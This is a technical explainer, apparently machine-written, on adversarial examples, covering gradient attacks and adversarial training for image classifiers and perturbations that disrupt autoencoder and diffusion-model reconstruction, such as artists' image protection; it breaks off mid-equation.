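# Adversarial examples: from fooling classifiers to stopping generative models reconstructing an image

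## Classifiers, generative image models and what reconstructing an image means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model fails on it, though a person would hardly notice the change. Much of the early research concerned classifiers, which are programs that label inputs, such as emails as spam or not spam, or photographs as dogs or cats. Researchers later applied the same technique to generative image models, which produce pictures instead of labels. The aim there is often to stop a model from copying, editing or imitating a particular image.

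Given a photograph of a woman standing with her dog in a park, a classifier returns a label, "dog". An image editor given the same photograph and the instruction "make it snow" returns a new photograph, in which the woman, the dog and the park should look the same except for the snow. The classifier can discard nearly everything in the picture and still be right, but the editor has to preserve most of it. The editor can therefore go wrong in many more ways, and it is less obvious what counts as going wrong.

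### The classifier and the gradient of its loss

A computer stores the photograph x as a list of numbers. A colour image 512 pixels wide and 512 high has 786,432 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. They range from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after division by 255. A classifier turns this list into one probability per label. Its loss is a number that measures how poorly these probabilities match the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the correct label is "dog", a classifier that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3.

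Training relies on the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's weights, its adjustable numbers. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss also depends on the pixels. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation gives a slope for every pixel value, which is how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Changing the pixels in the direction of this input gradient raises the loss, making the classifier worse on this one picture without changing the model.

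The change to the pixels, the perturbation δ, has to stay small, and its size can be measured in more than one way. Suppose an image has only three pixel values and δ = (2, −1, 2) on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 2. The perturbation (3, 0, 0) also has an ℓ2 norm of 3, but its ℓ∞ norm is 3 rather than 2. A limit on the ℓ2 norm therefore restricts the total change but lets an attacker concentrate it in a few pixels, while a limit on the ℓ∞ norm caps the change to each pixel value but lets all of them change. Most work on protecting images sets an ℓ∞ budget ε such as 8/255, which allows each value to shift by at most 8 of the 255 levels. If all 786,432 values of the 512-pixel photograph shift by that full amount, the ℓ2 norm reaches about 28 on the 0–1 scale, although each value has moved by only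 about 3% of its range.

### Autoencoders

The simplest network that reconstructs an image is an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses an image x into a shorter list of numbers called the latent, and its decoder D turns the latent back into an image. Training minimises the difference between x and its reconstruction D(E(x)). *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains that the latent's smaller size keeps the network from learning the trivial solution of copying its input. The encoder has to keep what is useful for rebuilding typical images and discard the rest.

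A plain autoencoder reconstructs images well but is poor at generating new ones. Its decoder usually turns a randomly chosen latent into nonsense because nothing in training gave the latent space any structure, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which addresses this by making the encoder's output slightly random. For each latent number, the encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation, and the decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian, or bell curve, that they define. The training loss has two parts. The first is the reconstruction error, which reduces to a scaled squared difference between the image and its reconstruction when the decoder's output is Gaussian. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution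 departs from a standard Gaussian. Without the penalty, the model could lower its reconstruction error by sending each image to its own narrow, distant region of the latent space, leaving the space between them empty, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, a little at a time. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most later work builds. It starts from a fixed recipe for ruining an image. At step t the noisy image is

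x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1−ᾱ_t) n,

where n is Gaussian noise, fresh random static of the same size as the image, and ᾱ_t is the share of the signal's variance that is left. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. On their schedule ᾱ_t falls to roughly one half by step 250 and 8% by step 500, and by the last step it is about 0.00004, so that x_t is static for all practical purposes. The formula jumps straight to any step, which makes training cheap.

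The network itself, the denoiser n_θ, receives x_t and the step number and estimates the noise. Each round of training draws an image, a random step and some random noise, mixes them by the formula, and nudges the weights to reduce ‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖². Averaged over images, steps and noise, this is the denoising loss. It looks like a statement about noise, but it is also one about the image. Anyone who knows x_t and has an estimate of the noise can solve the formula for the clean image:

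x̂ = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) n_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

The squared error of this guess, ‖x − x̂‖², equals the squared error in the predicted noise multiplied by (1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t. This factor is about 0.9 at step 250 and nearly 12 at step 500. Any error in the denoiser's noise prediction therefore produces an error in the reconstructed image, and the same noise error produces a larger image error at higher noise levels.

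To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure static at the last step. It runs the denoiser, subtracts a small portion of the estimated noise, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats this, working back to step 0. Text-to-image models also give the denoiser the prompt at every step.

Diffusion models that run this process directly on pixels are called pixel-space diffusion models, and they require a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder first converts a given image x into a latent z = E(x). The noising formula then applies to z instead of x, and the denoiser estimates the noise in the latents. The decoder runs once, after the final denoising step. When the model generates an image from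 a prompt alone, it starts from random latents and doesn't need the encoder. It needs the encoder when someone supplies an image, such as a photograph containing a perturbation.

An autoencoder that shrinks each side eightfold and keeps four numbers per position reduces the 786,432 values of a 512-pixel photograph to 16,384. This loses detail even from unaltered images. Rombach and colleagues measured reconstructions of ordinary photographs by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels that rises as two images get closer. Their eightfold autoencoder of this kind averaged 24.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 16 levels out of 255 per pixel value. One that shrinks each side only twofold averaged 32.5 decibels, or about 6 levels. The eightfold autoencoder's typical error is therefore about twice 8/255, a common limit on adversarial changes to pixel values. A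 difference between input and output is thus weak evidence of a successful attack by itself, and a fair test compares the model's output for the perturbed image with its output for the clean one.

### Four ways to use a given image

"Reconstruction" has an obvious meaning for an autoencoder, but for a diffusion model its meaning depends on which of at least four ways the image enters the model.

The most direct way to reconstruct an image with a diffusion model is to add some noise to it and then denoise it. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) devised this method, *SDEdit*, to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic scenes, and it needs no extra training. The user picks a starting time t₀ between 0, the untouched input, and 1, pure noise. More noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input. Meng and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable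 inputs. They also proved that, if the network's output is bounded, the distance between input and result stays with high probability below a limit that grows with the noise. In a photo of a park, for example, the layout survives but the model generates different leaves on each run. Reconstruction here means producing a plausible picture with the same structure, whose pixels may differ from the original's.

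A second route removes the randomness. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, kept the training of Ho and colleagues and changed the sampler, so that each step is a fixed function of the one before:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂ + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) n_θ(x_t, t).

At each step, DDIM forms a guess x̂ of the clean image, then mixes the estimated noise back in at the next lower level. Because nothing is random, the procedure can also run in reverse, from a photograph to the noise that would regenerate it, which is called DDIM inversion. The inversion is approximate because it uses the noise estimate at one level in place of the estimate at the next, and smaller steps reduce the error. On small test images, Song and colleagues measured a mean squared reconstruction error, on a 0–1 scale, of 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. Here reconstruction does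 mean getting the pixels back, and an editor can alter part of the picture by changing the prompt when regenerating it from the noise.

In practice, reconstruction is less accurate than those figures suggest. Text-to-image models usually run with classifier-free guidance, in which the sampler compares the denoiser's estimates with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. *MDP* (2023), a paper on text-guided editing, calls the reconstructions from DDIM inversion unsatisfying under guidance. *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) describes a common fix, null-text inversion, which adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt at every step until the denoising path follows the inversion path. Any reconstruction error caused by a perturbation adds to the error that was already there.

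Customisation, the third route, treats the image as training data. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) took three to five pictures of an object or a style and searched for a new "word" to describe it. Their method, textual inversion, freezes the model and trains only the word's embedding, the vector that represents it in the text encoder, for 5,000 steps to minimise the denoising loss on those pictures. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) instead retrained the model's own layers. They paired three to five photographs of one subject, such as a dog, with a prompt like "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. To keep the model from drawing every dog as this one, they also trained it on pictures of various dogs that it had generated before retraining. About 1,000 iterations were enough, or five minutes on one A100 graphics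 card.

Gal and colleagues call their search a reconstruction task because the training loss measures how well the model recovers the sample pictures from noise. Afterwards, the user wants new pictures of the subject in other settings, such as a dog on a beach. Researchers judge these pictures by their likeness to the subject, using networks that compare image features. On one such score, DINO, real photographs of the subjects reached 0.774, DreamBooth 0.668 and textual inversion 0.569, with both methods using Stable Diffusion. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to textual inversion's frozen model, which limits what a single new word can express.

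The last route gives the photograph to the denoiser as a reference, without adding noise to it. The general method comes from Rombach and colleagues, whose denoiser can take in side information, such as text or a map of which regions are sky and which are road, in two ways. The first stacks the information onto the noisy latent as extra channels. The second, cross-attention, encodes it as a set of vectors, and layers inside the denoiser take weighted averages of those vectors, with weights that depend on the current state of the picture. An editor can start from random noise and still keep the woman's face if it receives the photograph in one of these ways or, as many recent editors do, through attention to the source image itself. Reconstruction here means keeping everything the instruction doesn't ask to change, so "make it snow" should not change the dog's breed.

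These differences matter for judging an attack. A perturbation that prevents pixel-perfect inversion may not stop a customised model from producing a likeness. An edit can also fail to follow its instruction while still reproducing the original photograph accurately.

### One act, called both attack and protection

When someone attacks a classifier, the person who computes the perturbation is the adversary, and the model's operator is the one who needs defending. Research on diffusion models has adopted this vocabulary. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) lists adversarial attacks as a threat to the model, alongside hidden backdoors and attempts to find out whose data the model was trained on, and reviews the countermeasures to each.

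The person computing the perturbation for a protected image is often its owner, such as a painter or the woman in the park, and the adversary is whoever wants to imitate the painting or alter the photograph without permission. The code can be identical to that used in an attack. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) uses both terms within a page, calling the perturbations attacks when describing how to compute them and protection when discussing Glaze and Mist, two tools that artists use. Purification, processing that strips out the perturbation, is a defence for the operator of a classifier, but it also lets someone with a stolen painting get around its protection. Similarly, a model that is robust to perturbations helps the operator but makes the painter's protection less effective.

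Protecting a photograph also changes who acts first. Someone attacking a classifier can usually wait until the model is in service, try an image, and try again if it fails. The owner of a photograph has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model available at the time, then publish the result. Anyone who downloads the picture can choose a different model, compress or purify the file beforehand, or wait a year for better software, and the owner cannot recall the copies to perturb them again.

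## The untargeted adversarial example against a classifier

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success. The attacker takes a photograph that the classifier gets right, sets a limit on how far each pixel value may move, and looks for the change within that limit that raises the classifier's loss the most:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i.

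Here x is the photograph, with pixel values from 0 to 1; y is its correct label; f is the classifier; and L is the cross-entropy loss. The first constraint keeps the perturbation δ within the budget ε. The second keeps every pixel value in the range an image file can store.

The attacker wants the classifier to make an error, but the formula maximises a loss because the loss changes smoothly as the image changes. A tiny change to one pixel almost never turns a right label into a wrong one, so the slope of the error is zero nearly everywhere and can't be used to choose a direction. A high loss usually goes with a wrong label, but not always. With ten labels, a loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the correct label has more than half the probability, so the classifier chooses it. A loss above ln 10, about 2.30, means that the correct label has less than a tenth, so some other label must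 have more. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the other labels share the remaining probability. Because a perturbation can raise the loss a good deal and still fail, researchers count wrong labels when they report results.

The norm is also a stand-in, because the attacker wants a change that people don't notice, and ‖δ‖∞ measures only the largest change to any one number. Sliding a photograph one pixel to the left changes the values along sharp edges by far more than 8 levels out of 255, yet hardly anyone would see it. A faint regular pattern can stay within 8 levels and still be visible against a clear sky. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner attacked classifiers under ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts the pixels that change, and cautioned that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. Large budgets also make the problem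 meaningless. An attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

### Targeted and minimum-distance attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t in advance and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) under the same two constraints. If the photograph shows a dog, an untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier outputs any other label, such as "wolf" or "cat", while an attack aimed at "ostrich" succeeds only when it outputs "ostrich".

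The earliest work on neural networks fixed the label and left the size open. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who introduced the term "adversarial example", looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to the classifier labelling x + δ as t, and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i.

The smallest perturbation that produces a target label t is hard to compute exactly for a neural network. An attacker can instead minimise a weighted sum, c‖δ‖ + L(f(x + δ), t), and search over the weight c for a solution that the classifier labels t. This form measures how large a perturbation a given failure needs, while the budget form limits the perturbation to a size ε and measures how much damage it can do. Most benchmarks use the budget form because everyone can then test at the same ε.

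Carlini and Wagner kept the minimum-distance form and changed the loss. Their attack works on the logits Z, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities in its last step. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ), −κ ).

The inner difference is the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score. Once the target's score is higher by the margin κ, this term stops falling, and further optimisation only shrinks the perturbation. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote the perturbed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimised w. They tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

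The choice of loss matters because the search has to balance the loss against the size of the perturbation throughout. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" reports that one loss based on the output probabilities had an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, when the size of the perturbation has almost no influence. The logit margin avoids this problem. With it, the attack reached its target label on every image tested. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to produce any chosen label.

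Carlini and Wagner also used their attack to break defensive distillation, whose inventors had reported that it cut the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence divides the logits by a constant such as 100 during training and drops the division afterwards. The network compensates by learning much larger logits, and the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The probabilities are then so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so earlier attacks made no progress. Adversarial examples still existed, and Carlini and Wagner found them for 100% of images. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because the attack itself may be flawed.

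### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

The quickest way to solve the budget form is to treat the loss as a straight line. For a small perturbation,

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + Σ g_i δ_i,

where g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i. Only the sum depends on δ. Since the ℓ∞ budget limits each δ_i separately, the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately, by raising the pixel value by the full ε where the slope is positive and lowering it by the full ε where the slope is negative. In one line,

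δ = ε · sign(g),

and the estimated loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single gradient calculation, followed by clipping to valid pixel values, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Under an ℓ2 budget the best perturbation is proportional to g itself, so it puts most of the change where the slopes are steepest.

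The straight line is only an approximation, and it gets worse further from x. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used, it runs as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative.
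4. Project: if a value has moved more than ε from the original photograph, put it back at the edge of the allowed range.
5. Clip every value to between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

Suppose ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel value started at 100 and is now 107, the next step can raise it to 109, and the projection then returns it to 108. If a value started at 252, the budget allows it to reach 260, but clipping limits it to 255.

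The loss has many peaks inside the budget, and a gradient method climbs only the nearest one. The random start lets an attacker run the attack several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of several test images. The peaks they found were far apart, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but almost equally high. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, though their experiments can't rule out a rare, isolated peak that is much higher.

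### Why many tiny changes add up

A simple classifier shows how changes too small to see can flip an image's label. The classifier takes a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values, multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the products. The total is the logit, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into the probability of "dog". Suppose a photograph of a dog gives a logit of 0.5. The probability is then 0.62, so the classifier labels the photograph correctly.

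The budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. To lower the logit as much as possible, the attacker lowers every pixel value with a positive weight by 0.031 and raises every pixel value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the logit by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. The logit falls to −0.46 and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.39, so the label flips.

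If the attacker chose at random whether to raise or lower each pixel value, most of the effects on the logit would cancel. The typical total would grow with the square root of the number of pixel values, which is about 55 here, instead of with the number itself. The logit would shift by about 0.017, and the probability would stay at roughly 0.62. For random directions to shift the logit by 0.96, each value would have to move by about 443 levels, which is more than the range from 0 to 255 allows.

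For d pixel values and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation shifts the logit by εmd, while a random one shifts it by roughly εm√d. Choosing the direction of each change therefore multiplies the shift by roughly √d, which is 55 for this image and about 887 for a colour photograph 512 pixels square. The larger photograph looks no more altered, because the limit on the change to each pixel value is the same. If m shrank in proportion to 1/d, however, extra pixels would not increase the worst-case shift.

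The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier, because the classifier's logit is a linear function of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of them before the attack and 99% after an attack with ε = 0.25.

### The first experiments

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network they studied. Much of their work used MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Two small networks misread about 1.6% of test digits. Adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel for one and 0.065 for the other, on a 0–1 scale, reduced their accuracy on training digits to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is stronger than either perturbation, yet it caused no errors in these networks. With a standard deviation of 1, the noise made the digits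 hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%.

Adversarial examples also fooled a classifier built on top of an autoencoder, though this took a somewhat larger distortion, 0.086. They fooled purely linear classifiers too. One of these took a distortion of 0.14 to fool because its training had strongly penalised large weights, but it misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits, compared with 7.4% for one with a mild penalty.

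The perturbations were even smaller on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a varied set of pictures as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than 2 levels out of 255. Some of their adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on different data.

These attacks relied on a slow optimiser. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single gradient step was often enough. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, another network's error rate was 87.15% with ε = 0.1. These values of ε are much larger than the 8/255 that later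 became standard, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so people can still read them after a change of 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 value applies to rescaled pixels.

### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on equal parts ordinary and perturbed digits, recomputing the perturbations as the network changed. The deeper network's error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they added random noise of the same size to the training digits instead, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbations, as the linear example would suggest.

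Mądry and colleagues wrote this defence as a single problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and the average runs over the training images. The inner maximum is the untargeted attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the classifier learns from the worst version of each image instead of the image itself. If the outer problem reaches a low enough loss on an image, no perturbation within the budget can change its label.

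Each step of adversarial training first attacks a batch of images using the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks aren't smooth, and an attack finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case loss fall steadily. With seven attack steps per image, each update takes about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

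They found that training has to use a strong attack. At large budgets, networks trained on one-step perturbations learned to resist only those and had no robustness against projected gradient descent. Network size also mattered, because the boundary between two classes now has to avoid a whole box around each image, which requires a more complicated shape than avoiding a single point. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class.

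In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the best MNIST network, tested with ε = 0.3, classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under 40 steps of projected gradient descent and to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Accuracy was much lower on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, at 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The same architecture scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

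### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, depends on the attack as much as on the classifier. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein addressed this in 2020 with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. When they re-tested more than 50 defended models, most had a robust accuracy over ten percentage points lower than reported, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

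*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with all 186 adversarially trained models on four of its tracks. The most robust model on each track scored as follows.

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
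| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four are versions of MeanSparse, a method from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer model on the leaderboard in July 2026. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.28%. The real gain is probably larger, because the 2017 figure was measured against 20 steps of projected gradient descent and the newer one against AutoAttack, which is a harder test.

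Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. In Bunzel's survey, they scored on average 7.9 points lower than ordinary networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Individual papers rarely show this loss because they tend to compare a new robust model with earlier robust models.

More computing power may not close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model size and the amount and quality of training data. Their best network reached 74% under AutoAttack, and the trend they fitted levels off near 90%. They then showed people some images that had fooled this network and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the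 attacked images no longer looked like their original class. The human study was small, but if it is right, a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what such a tiny image shows, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target.

Even so, a gap of about 15 points remains between the best CIFAR-10 classifiers and that estimate for people. Robustness to one kind of perturbation also carries over poorly to others. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Accuracy fell below random guessing when each model faced the attack that hurt it most. Other defences purify the image before classifying it, and some methods prove robustness to small perturbations. RobustBench mostly tracks robustness measured by running attacks, so a score there is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

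### Competing explanations

Researchers still disagree about why classifiers have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed local linearity. Designers build modern networks to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and a linear function of thousands of inputs is vulnerable to the attack in the worked example. Two findings support this explanation: a method derived from a linear approximation fools deep networks, and purely linear classifiers are vulnerable too. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as the generally accepted view.

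*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many networks are made of flat pieces joined at creases, so one can count the pieces that a line through the image crosses. The direction given by the fast gradient sign method crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. That conclusion seems too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, and the network's output can then be nearly linear along a line that crosses many of them. Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's logit rose almost linearly on the way from a clean image to an adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. The curvature still matters, since on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, many small steps lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points more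 than one large step did.

Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to patterns that are so easy to disturb. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function that maps an image to a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust otherwise. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier learns both kinds.

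In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong label for it, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier give that label. They stored the perturbed images under the wrong labels and trained a new network on them. To a person, this training set looked mislabelled, and a picture of a dog might be filed under "cat". Yet the new network scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, it should have done no better than chance, which is 10%.

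A second version of the experiment tested whether traces of the visible content had helped. In this version, the wrong label depended on the right one, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would misclassify the test images. The network still scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes they imitated.

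Ilyas and colleagues started from unrelated pictures and altered them to produce the same internal features in an adversarially trained network as the original training images did. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had some robustness to adversarial examples. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability to these examples therefore depends partly on the training data.

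This is strong evidence that some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about the real classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Researchers also dispute what the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if the patterns were as useful as natural ones, they should also let a network learn good general representations of images.

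In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a newer explanation based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap slightly. On normal images few features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, and the overlaps then add up to a large false signal for some other feature. This would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since features that share neurons need not be related.

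Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks, small autoencoders that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units. These networks have no labels, and the attack on them maximises the squared error of the reconstruction. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a full-sized image classifier, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a formula for the attack doesn't establish the cause.

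## From a wrong label to a failed reconstruction

A model that returns an image has no correct label for an attack to push it away from, but there is an obvious standard for its output: the image it received. Let R stand for the whole reconstruction map, which for an autoencoder takes x to D(E(x)), and let d measure how much two images differ. The untargeted attack then becomes

maximise d(R(x + δ), x) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i.

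The constraints are those of the classifier attack, and projected gradient descent works here too, as long as R and d have usable gradients.

### The reference image and the distance

Many researchers instead measure damage as the distance from the clean reconstruction, and maximise d(R(x + δ), R(x)). Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the photograph and 116 in the clean reconstruction. If a perturbation pushes the reconstructed value to 132, the error against the photograph is 32 levels, but the perturbation caused only 16 of them. If it pushes the value to 100, the model reproduces that pixel perfectly, yet the distance from the clean reconstruction is still 16. Whenever d obeys the triangle inequality, the two distances differ by at most d(R(x), x). The choice therefore matters little for a model that reconstructs well, but it matters more for the autoencoders in latent diffusion models,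 which lose detail even from clean images.

Measuring the distance from R(x) also means the attack can't start at δ = 0. The squared distance there is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. The random start of projected gradient descent avoids this by perturbing the image slightly.

The usual d is the squared difference between pixel values, which is smooth and takes little compute to calculate. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, also tried the Wasserstein distance, which measures the work needed to turn one distribution into another, and cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. They tested all three because none works best on every model. An attacker can also measure the distance between the latents E(x + δ) and E(x). This avoids running the decoder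 at every step, but a large change in the latent doesn't guarantee a large change in the picture.

### Why the model has to amplify the perturbation

If R returned every input unchanged, R(x + δ) − R(x) would equal δ, and an invisible change to the input would produce the same invisible change in the output. An attacker limited to small perturbations can do visible damage only if the model amplifies them. If each pixel value can change by at most 8 levels, shifting the output by a typical 40 levels requires at least fivefold amplification.

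The simplest case is a linear R, which is multiplication by a matrix. The matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions. Under an ℓ2 budget, the greatest possible damage is ε times the largest singular value, and the attacker achieves it by pointing δ in the direction that R stretches most. If that singular value is 12, a perturbation of length 0.03 moves the output by 0.36. In a direction with a singular value of 0.1, a perturbation of the same length moves it by only 0.003.

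The best linear autoencoder for a set of images does not amplify perturbations. It projects each image onto the directions in which the set varies most, and the singular values of such a projection are all 1 or 0. Deep autoencoders have no such guarantee. Training lowers their errors on the training images, but it does not directly limit how steeply the output changes in directions in which those images never vary.

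For a small perturbation, a deep autoencoder behaves roughly like a linear map:

R(x + δ) ≈ R(x) + J_D J_E δ,

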